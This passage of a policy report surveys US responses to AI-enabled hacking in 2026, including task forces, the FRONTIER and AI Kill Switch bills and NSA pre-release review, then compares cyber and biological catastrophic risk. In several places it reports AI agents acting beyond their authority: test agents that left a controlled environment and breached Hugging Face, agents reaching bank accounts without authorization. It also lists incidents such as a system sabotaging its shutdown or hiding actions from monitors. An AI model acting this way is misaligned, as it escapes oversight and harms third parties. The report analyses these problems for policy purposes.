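A reporting duty would have helped less at Hugging Face than in some other cases. OpenAI went public the day after finding evidence that implicated its own agents, and a company cannot report an attack it hasn't noticed. A duty to report near misses might have done more, because it could have covered the suspicious activity in June. But it would also produce many reports of harmless events, which government staff would need the time and skill to read.

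Critics doubted that the Force was the right body for this work. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, was missing from the project. The omission is serious because CISA works with critical infrastructure operators, including under Trump's June order. CISA could still contribute from outside the leadership, since the Force was to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

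Two House Democrats had other objections. Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Some legislators preferred binding measures, such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The Justice Department's task force

On October 13, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a separate Super Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department. ExecutiveGov reports that the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases against foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI. It absorbed the department's earlier AI task force and will advise prosecutors on AI-related crimes. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when an investigation begins and before they file charges or settle a case.

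Most of this work concerns deliberate misuse. It would help against an extortionist who uses Claude to steal hospital records, but it is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. Computer-crime laws generally punish people who break in knowingly, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about the break-in. The task force could still affect developers through the guidance it will write on judging companies' compliance programs. One of its leaders also said the department would press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

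### The November meeting on reporting

On November 12, members of the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to report AI-powered cyberattacks. According to CNA, they considered how companies could share details of attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

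Victims and developers need different incentives to report attacks. A bank that reports an attack may face lawsuits from its customers, so legal protection could persuade it to report. But protection that is too broad could shield a bank that ignored basic security. A developer whose agent attacked the bank has a stronger reason not to report it, and may be the only one able to identify the source. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions from the intrusion and still could not tell which model was responsible.

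The meeting took place shortly before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire in December. The act protects companies from some legal risks, including those under wiretapping rules, when they monitor their networks to defend them. Businesses also rely on it when they share threat information with one another and the government.

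## Hearings and bills in the US Congress, 2024 to November 2026

A general duty on developers to report AI incidents would probably need an act of Congress. Members introduced many bills on frontier models between 2024 and late 2026, but Congress had passed no comprehensive law by December 2026. In 2024, the bills listed hacking as one of several weapons that a model might help someone use. By November 2026, members were writing bills about hacking alone, and their broader safety bills also covered AI agents that attack without instructions.

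### From a list of weapons to hearings on hacking

S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill, grouped cyber threats with CBRN weapons, as Biden's executive order had done. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office and established oversight of frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

Congress held hearings specifically on AI-enabled hacking after Anthropic reported in November 2025 that GTG-1002, a Chinese group, had used Claude for espionage. The House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA, took up the subject in December. In May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, Anthropic gave committee members a live demonstration of Mythos, one of the first in Congress. Such a demonstration can illustrate a danger but provides limited evidence of how often a model fails.

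The committee's cybersecurity panel held a fuller hearing on June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, said that skilled researchers had until recently needed months to find a serious unknown flaw, and that frontier models were "collapsing that timeline". He asked members to imagine a Chinese state hacker with such a model inside the American power grid. He then turned to biological weapons, which had come first at the Senate hearing of July 2023, and warned that an adversary could copy an American model and strip out its safeguards.

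Tech Policy Press lists four witnesses: Sandra Joyce of Google's threat-intelligence group, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Jack Cable of the software security firm Corridor, and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. None worked mainly on biosecurity, so the panel was poorly placed to assess Ogles's second warning. On hacking, Google was more hopeful than Ogles about the long run in its written testimony, but agreed that attackers might gain first. Ogles said he would watch how well CISA turned early access to models into practical help for critical infrastructure operators.

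### The FRONTIER Act

On the day of that hearing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it up, and its rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23.

The act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each tier also has the duties of the one below:

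- Any developer of such a model would publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a verification organization licensed by the government.

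The auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises, and the verification organization would judge whether its safeguards were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That aim is sensible but hard to apply, because a verifier would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a billion-dollar attack.

Like the state laws, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and it sets the same loss thresholds. Unlike theirs, its clause on helping people develop or release weapons covers a "cyber weapon" as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

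That addition could close much of the gap in the state definitions. If criminals used a model to disable a hospital network and approved every stage themselves, the state laws would probably not cover the attack. The FRONTIER Act might cover it if the model had given help that was not publicly available. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon". A new exploit probably qualifies, but advice on which employee to deceive probably does not.

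The bill also treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, however little damage it causes. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but only after discovering that its own agents were responsible.

If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons and, if the developer asked, defend them at a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. These rules would have given Anthropic much more protection than it had in June, when it withdrew Fable 5 in response to a letter that gave no details. But officials might still restrict a model under export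 law by citing a different danger, such as foreign military intelligence.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require a company to be able to cut off a user, stop its model from running, or shut the system down completely. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

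The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director, could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". These include an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

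Reps. Lieu and Moran said their bill addressed the problems behind the Hugging Face attack (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill probably would not have applied to the attack, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so its drafters had probably not considered such a case.

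The secretary could act only after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would allow an order when a catastrophe was impending. Neither power would have much effect on a model people had already downloaded.

Rep. Ted Lieu wanted the "AI Kill Switch" bill passed in 2026. In August, he pointed to models that were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

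### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted the government to examine AI models before anyone outside the company could use them. On June 2, he called Trump's executive order on AI a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He announced a bill in September and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

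MeriTalk describes a mandatory review that would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Department would write rules for the models covered, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying a substantially changed version, the developer would give the NSA access to it. The developer would also hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
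3. The NSA would have 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The government could extend the review once, by another 30 days.
4. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway.

Under Gottheimer's proposal, the review would end within 30 days of a company handing over a model, or within 60 with an extension. The 60-day maximum falls between the 90 days in the draft order that Trump rejected and the 30 in the one he signed, but Gottheimer's review would be compulsory.

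The deadline protects companies from an official who never answers. But an NSA with too few testers might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. That could easily happen if several developers submitted models in the same month.

Thirty days suits tests of hacking better than tests of biology, because a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes longer. The NSA would have to rely on written tests of biological knowledge and on existing studies. It would also need outside biologists, since its own expertise is in communications and computer security.

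Gottheimer argued that private testing organizations could help developers but could not replace the government, because they lacked the capacity and the security clearances. This is persuasive for tests that depend on secret intelligence, but less so as a reason to give the NSA the final judgement. The agency hacks foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to keep a flaw found by a new model secret rather than have it fixed. The bill would at least settle one legal doubt about the June order, namely whether a president could require such reviews without Congress.

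A mandatory review before release would still not cover models like the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, unless Commerce's rules counted internal use as deployment.

### Bills on cyber defense

Members also proposed narrower measures that would place few or no duties on AI developers. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on October 22, would bring AI companies and infrastructure operators together under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defense. NIST would also work with industry on preventing distillation attacks, in which an outsider extracts a model's abilities, according to MeriTalk.

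NIST would have 180 days to set up the group and another year to publish its defensive standards, about 18 months in all. The length of hacking task that models can complete would double nearly four times in that period at the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026. General standards on permissions and monitoring might still be useful by then, but advice tied to particular models would be out of date.

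On November 18, the House Homeland Security Committee announced four bills to strengthen CISA and federal networks. The most original is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. Its findings could not make anyone civilly or criminally liable, which might encourage companies to be candid, but the board could not require them to change anything.

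| Bill | Sponsors | Main duty | Risks named | Enforcement | Status by December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Reports, audits and outside verification | CBRN and cyber weapons; unsupervised attacks; loss of control | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | In House committees; Trahan rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Ability to shut a system down; incident reports within 15 days | Unintended harm; loss of control | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | Introduced July 23; Lieu plans to keep pressing for it |
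| AI Cyber Defense Act | Harrigan (R), Whitesides (D) | NIST to develop voluntary standards | Attacks on infrastructure; distillation | None on developers | In the House Science Committee |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | NSA review before release | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | In the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
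| ROOT CAUSE Act | Luttrell (R), Torres (D) | Board at CISA to investigate incidents | Major cyber incidents, including AI-linked ones | None | Introduced by November 18 |
| AI INSIGHT Act | Van Epps (R) | CISA to help agencies track and limit their AI agents | Attacks on agents in federal systems | Rules for federal civilian agencies | Introduced by November 18 |
| SECURE IT Act | Ogles (R), Garbarino (R) | Puts CISA's role in protecting the IT sector into law | Dependence on shared technology | None on developers | Introduced by November 18 |
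| BRIDGE AI Act | Fong (R) | Pilot program to bring AI specialists into CISA | Shortage of expertise | None | Introduced by November 18 |

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two bills that would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Liability could cover cases that computer-crime law handles badly because nobody at the developer intended a break-in. Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for finding and controlling agents inside an organization's network.

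### The Cantwell and Rounds letter

On November 17, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton to ask for a national cyber defense plan. They cited four recent events: the PHP flaws, AI agents that had accessed bank customers' accounts without authorization, a series of cyberattacks in Japan, and a test in which the Chinese model Qwen tried to contact a server in China.

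The senators' letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, best supports the PHP case, in which AI did find dangerous flaws. They acknowledged that banks sometimes could not tell a rogue agent from one working for a customer, and that the Qwen test did not establish deliberate malice. They did not mention biological weapons.

The senators wanted a "national cyber defense grand challenge" in which government, industry and researchers would use AI to repair widely used software. The challenge would have to show that AI could shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting the systems that contain it. This is a better target than the one in DARPA's contest because it includes the time owners take to install a fix. The senators also asked NIST to write security standards for the defensive agents, because these agents can damage the software they repair.

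### Money for CISA and the information-sharing law

MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA for fiscal year 2027, roughly 3% more than the year before. At least $5 million of it would pay for AI-enabled security tests of civilian agencies. Gottheimer wanted Congress to examine whether CISA had enough staff to help water systems and hospitals.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats, was due to expire in December 2026. Congress had kept it in force with short extensions, one of which lasted only until the end of September. ArcaMax reported that the Great American AI Act draft would have renewed it through fiscal 2035. If the law lapsed, some sharing would still be legal, but company lawyers might delay it. Even a day's delay could matter because AI is shortening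 the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. The law does not require AI developers to report anything, so it helps victims and security firms more than it helps anyone learn about misbehaving agents.

### Why no comprehensive law passed

The committee system was the most practical obstacle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been a single bill. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing there in November before a combined vote in December.

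The midterm elections slowed legislation further. In mid-September the House had only one week left before its election recess, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). More than 100 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, and Trump dismissed the AI executives' calls to slow down. Because neither man was pressing them to act, Republican committee chairmen had little reason to hurry.

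Members also disagreed about state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. The clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A single national rule would spare companies from conflicting demands, but it would replace existing state protections with federal ones that might be weaker or take years to arrive. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labor groups criticized the earlier draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development. In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,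 2026).

The safety rules themselves were less disputed. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, Saxena reported. A bill containing only those measures might have passed more easily, but it would also have lost some support, because overriding state laws was the main thing industry stood to gain from a federal law.

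### What the Democratic majorities may change

In November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Trahan had already begun to revise the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. She could probably get the bill through the new House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, Democrats would need 31 votes beyond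 their own in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

Democrats may achieve more at first through investigations than through legislation, because investigations need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena records such as OpenAI's June security alerts, and Democrats had put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their agenda. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. The same division of authority among committees had broken up the Great American AI Act.

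Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat in the House. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal safety standards, with independent verification and fines for developers that break them. Some members of both parties already support some form of binding rule, including the Republican sponsors of the kill-switch and NSA review bills.

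## Did cyber displace biology as the nearest-term catastrophic risk?

The claim that hacking has overtaken biology could mean that governments pay more attention to it, that it will cause serious harm sooner, that it is more likely to end in catastrophe, or that its worst case is as bad. On the public record, AI-enabled hacking has already hurt many organizations, and AI-assisted biological misuse has not. The White House also gave hacking more attention in 2026, although most laws and policies still name both risks. Whether hacking is more likely to end in catastrophe depends on how large a loss counts as one. Its worst case is probably less deadly than that of a contagious pathogen.

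### Attention in laws and budgets

Most new measures still mention biology, which suggests that hacking has not pushed it off the agenda, but the measures differ in what they require.

| Measure | Risks named | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | Both | Developers report safety tests, with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Both | Nothing binding |
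| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Both | Recommendations, the firmest of them on screening DNA orders |
| California, New York and Illinois laws, 2025 and 2026 | Both | Large developers assess and report both risks, but hacking only if the model acts unsupervised |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | Hacking | Deadlines for agencies; voluntary testing for developers |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 (lifted) | Not stated | A license for foreign access, after researchers got a model to identify software flaws |
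| White House accord, September 2026 | Both | Voluntary controls |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 (bill) | Both | NSA review before release, if it passes |
| US rules on synthetic DNA, 2026 | Biology | Conditions on ordering DNA |

Executive Order 14409 is the clearest case of hacking getting attention on its own. Section 2 gives agencies six tasks with deadlines of 30 or 60 days, including defending military networks, looking for grant money for AI tools that find flaws, and hiring cybersecurity specialists. It has no tasks on biology. But the order asks developers only for voluntary cooperation, while the state laws bind them. In 2026, officials had more new work on hacking than on biology, but AI companies' legal duties were still broader on biology because the state laws leave out hacks that a person supervises.

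Rules on biology also kept growing. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a US law that would make DNA suppliers screen every order and keep records, according to Hindustan Times. Such a law would put little burden on the signers' own companies, since the duty would fall on others. Congress had not passed one that autumn, but Homeland Security Newswire's November digest, *Our Picks*, lists a *Science* report that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise".

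Britain's funding announcement of October 24, 2026 gave more to biology than to cyber defense, even though it came in the same week as the emergency PHP fix, when ministers had strong reason to favor cyber. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* gives the breakdown. Biology got £165 million, of which £100 million was for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring pathogens and developing countermeasures. Cyber defense got £130 million. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for both dangers, got another £120 million.

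The headline figure in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) was larger, at up to £300 million, because it included up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the companies' contribution is model credits, computing power and technical support, which probably cost them less than the stated value. Excluding that contribution, ministers still promised more new public money for biology than for cyber defense. One package is weak evidence about total spending, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that cyber had displaced biology.

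### Which harm came first

If serious harm means real victims, it came from AI-enabled hacking before biology. Criminals had used Claude against hospitals and emergency services by August 2025, and spies later used AI agents to steal drone software and identity records.

Much less AI misuse has been documented in biology than in cyber. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project by itself, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen. However, Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, describes an alleged plot in India in which police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn how to make ricin, a poison. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. Ricin does not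 spread from person to person, so even a successful attack could not have started an epidemic.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked researchers whose work could support biological weapons. Digi24 puts the number of cases at five. In one, the researchers planned to mutate a dangerous bird flu virus so that it would spread more easily among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the plan alone does not prove bad intent. However, some of the users had looked for ways around Claude's restrictions after it refused them.

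### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Developers also judge how close a danger is by testing what their models can do. OpenAI has tracked both hacking and biological weapons since it published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. The current version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

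| | Biology and chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| First model treated as High | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
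| First model named Critical | None by September 2026 | September 2026 |

OpenAI's models reached the High level in biology seven months before they reached it in hacking, but they then went from High to Critical in hacking in about seven months. In biology, they were still at High after fourteen months. Judging by these classifications, an observer would have called biology the nearer risk in late 2025, but probably hacking a year later.

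OpenAI can treat a model as High as a precaution, so the designation does not show that novices have succeeded with it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a US commission on biotechnology found no meaningful increase in bioweapon risk from AI models as of late 2024, compared with existing sources of information. OpenAI treated a model as High months later, in summer 2025. The Active Site laboratory trial, which ran that summer, found no significant benefit for novices, though it was too small to rule one out.

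The evidence on hacking is more direct. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its next model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, the company confirmed the level and described several tests:

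- Given 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days along the way.
- In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath when someone opened a file.
- It combined several unknown flaws in an operating system so that an ordinary user could gain full control.

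These are impressive results, and OpenAI was disclosing the two V8 flaws to the maintainers, who could check them. But the published examples cover browsers and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI did not publish all its test results, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Astra stayed at High for biology and chemistry.

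Reaching OpenAI's Critical level first does not make hacking the nearer catastrophe, because OpenAI describes different consequences for hacking and biology at that level. It writes that a new biological threat as severe as the most dangerous known agents "could cause millions of deaths". It says hacking military or industrial systems could also be catastrophic, but gives no death toll. The biological level may also be harder to reach, because one route to it requires a model to complete laboratory work through connected equipment, while hacking can be done entirely on a computer.

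### Why companies' thresholds are not comparable

Anthropic instead divides chemical and biological risk into CB-1, which covers known weapons, and CB-2, which covers new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

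Anthropic has treated its leading models as dangerous in biology for some time. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help with weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, released that September, as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.

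CB-1 resembles OpenAI's High level in that both concern people with limited training and known weapons. But a model can reach High by helping someone create a threat, while CB-1 also requires help with using the weapon and the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI measures the help against tools available in 2021, so a model could count as High even if it helps no more than other chatbots on the market.

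The thresholds for new weapons differ even more. OpenAI asks whether a model can enable an expert to develop one. Anthropic now asks whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout development, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to Anthropic's policy. The earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet. A model that made a good expert much better might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

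Suppose a model helps an experienced virologist design a new pathogen in half the usual time, but cannot do the work without her. OpenAI might rate the model Critical if she could not have succeeded without it. Anthropic could reasonably place it below CB-2 because it has not replaced her.

Anthropic gave a yes-or-no answer on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5, but described the decision as much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the later Mythos 5.1, pointed to Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

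*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework, which combines helping beginners and designing new biological weapons in a single threshold. That framework's cyber threshold covers powerful automated attacks against "unsecured or secured targets", whereas OpenAI's High level for automated operations requires the targets to be reasonably well defended. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's, in either biology or cyber.

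OpenAI's own policies define dangerous hacking differently. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious people, which could cover a model that assists a human hacker. The Preparedness Framework requires that a model remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, and its examples are of automation. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and warned that models might greatly help human hackers before automating anything. The state laws have a similar gap. The commentary also said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high", but OpenAI reported crossing it less than 17 months after publishing it.

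A company's formal thresholds may also fail to explain its most important decision. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but the company's scaling policy did not require the restriction, so a count of the thresholds the model has crossed would leave that decision out.

Finally, these frameworks apply to each developer's own models, and some of the biological risk comes from other models. Hindustan Times reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialized models of genetic sequences to compose complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, but a relatively small model trained on the right biological data can design a complete virus genome. Frontier developers' tests might never include such a model.

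### How likely a catastrophe is

The largest recent survey cannot settle whether cyber or biology is more likely to become catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

The experts gave "weapons & cyberattacks" a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards against AI risks, with a 95% interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. That is about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant. With cost-effective safeguards, the estimate fell to 12%. About 27% of the experts named the category among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other risk.

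But that category combines hacking with autonomous weapons and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An expert who feared only a pandemic and one who feared only a power grid collapse could have given identical answers. Another category, dangerous capabilities, also includes both hacking and weapons development, so comparing the two categories does not separate cyber risk from biological risk either.

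The answer is harder to interpret because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $101 billion would count, as would an epidemic that killed two million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the threshold.

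The estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. Earlier forecasting tournaments that required around 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The 21% may also be inflated. Even with added safeguards, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues concede that some biases may have raised the estimates. The survey also predates Mythos, so it could not reflect the hacking tests of 2026.

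The published cases of AI-enabled hacking are far below the thresholds in the enacted state laws, which require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If each of the 17 organizations in the 2025 extortion campaign had paid $500,000, near the top of the usual range, the ransoms would have totaled $8.5 million, less than 1% of the damage threshold. Recovery costs would have had to be more than 100 times the ransoms to make up the difference, and even then a court might have treated the 17 break-ins as separate incidents.

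Nobody has reported losses on that scale from the attack on Hugging Face either. Victims often don't disclose their losses, so a larger case could have gone unreported.

Hacking is probably more likely than biology to cause a billion-dollar catastrophe, since ordinary malware has already caused losses that large. The record of everyday incidents is much less informative about catastrophes that kill a million people, and biology may well be the likelier cause of those.

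### How bad the worst case could be

NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in June 2017, shows how damaging a cyberattack can be without modern AI. It entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software, spread to businesses worldwide and wiped their computers. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pandemic shows how much harm a contagious pathogen can do, though it is not known to have been an attack.

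| Definition | Threshold | NotPetya | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier models | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Large enough, if most of the loss counted as property damage | Large enough |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Too small | Large enough |
| Saeri and colleagues' "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion | Too small | Large enough |

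One of the costliest cyberattacks on record was therefore about ten times the size of a catastrophe as state legislators define it, and about a tenth of the size under Saeri and colleagues' definition. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether AI-enabled hacking is a catastrophic risk because they define catastrophe differently.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* bases its case for biology on pathogens' ability to reproduce and spread around the world, whereas conventional weapons have local effects. Malware such as NotPetya can also copy itself and spread, so recovery distinguishes biology from cyber more clearly. A company can rebuild its computers from backups, often within weeks, but deaths from a disease are permanent. Treatments and vaccines for a new disease also take time to develop, and isolating infected people is harder than disconnecting computers.

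A cyberattack could still kill on a very large scale indirectly, by shutting down power and water across a country for weeks or interfering with nuclear weapons. Jim Mitre warned senators about a "splendid first cyber strike" that disabled an enemy's power to retaliate. The worst outcomes in these scenarios are comparable to a pandemic, but several other things would also have to go wrong, such as backup systems failing or a government deciding to go to war. Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, it can cause that much harm with fewer such steps.

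The financial system is the other common worry. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that payment and trading platforms are tightly connected and that disruptions can be hard to detect and undo. They do not estimate the cost of such a disruption, so their warning is a reason to plan for one, but not evidence that the loss would rival a pandemic's.

### Who puts which risk first

The Trump administration left biology out of the June order, which in practice put hacking first, but the order contains no argument that hacking is the graver danger. The Five Eyes agencies warned business leaders that they had months to prepare. In Britain, Kanishka Narayan called a major cyberattack "likely, if not inevitable". These statements are about how soon an attack might come, and one can accept them without believing that it would be worse than a pandemic.

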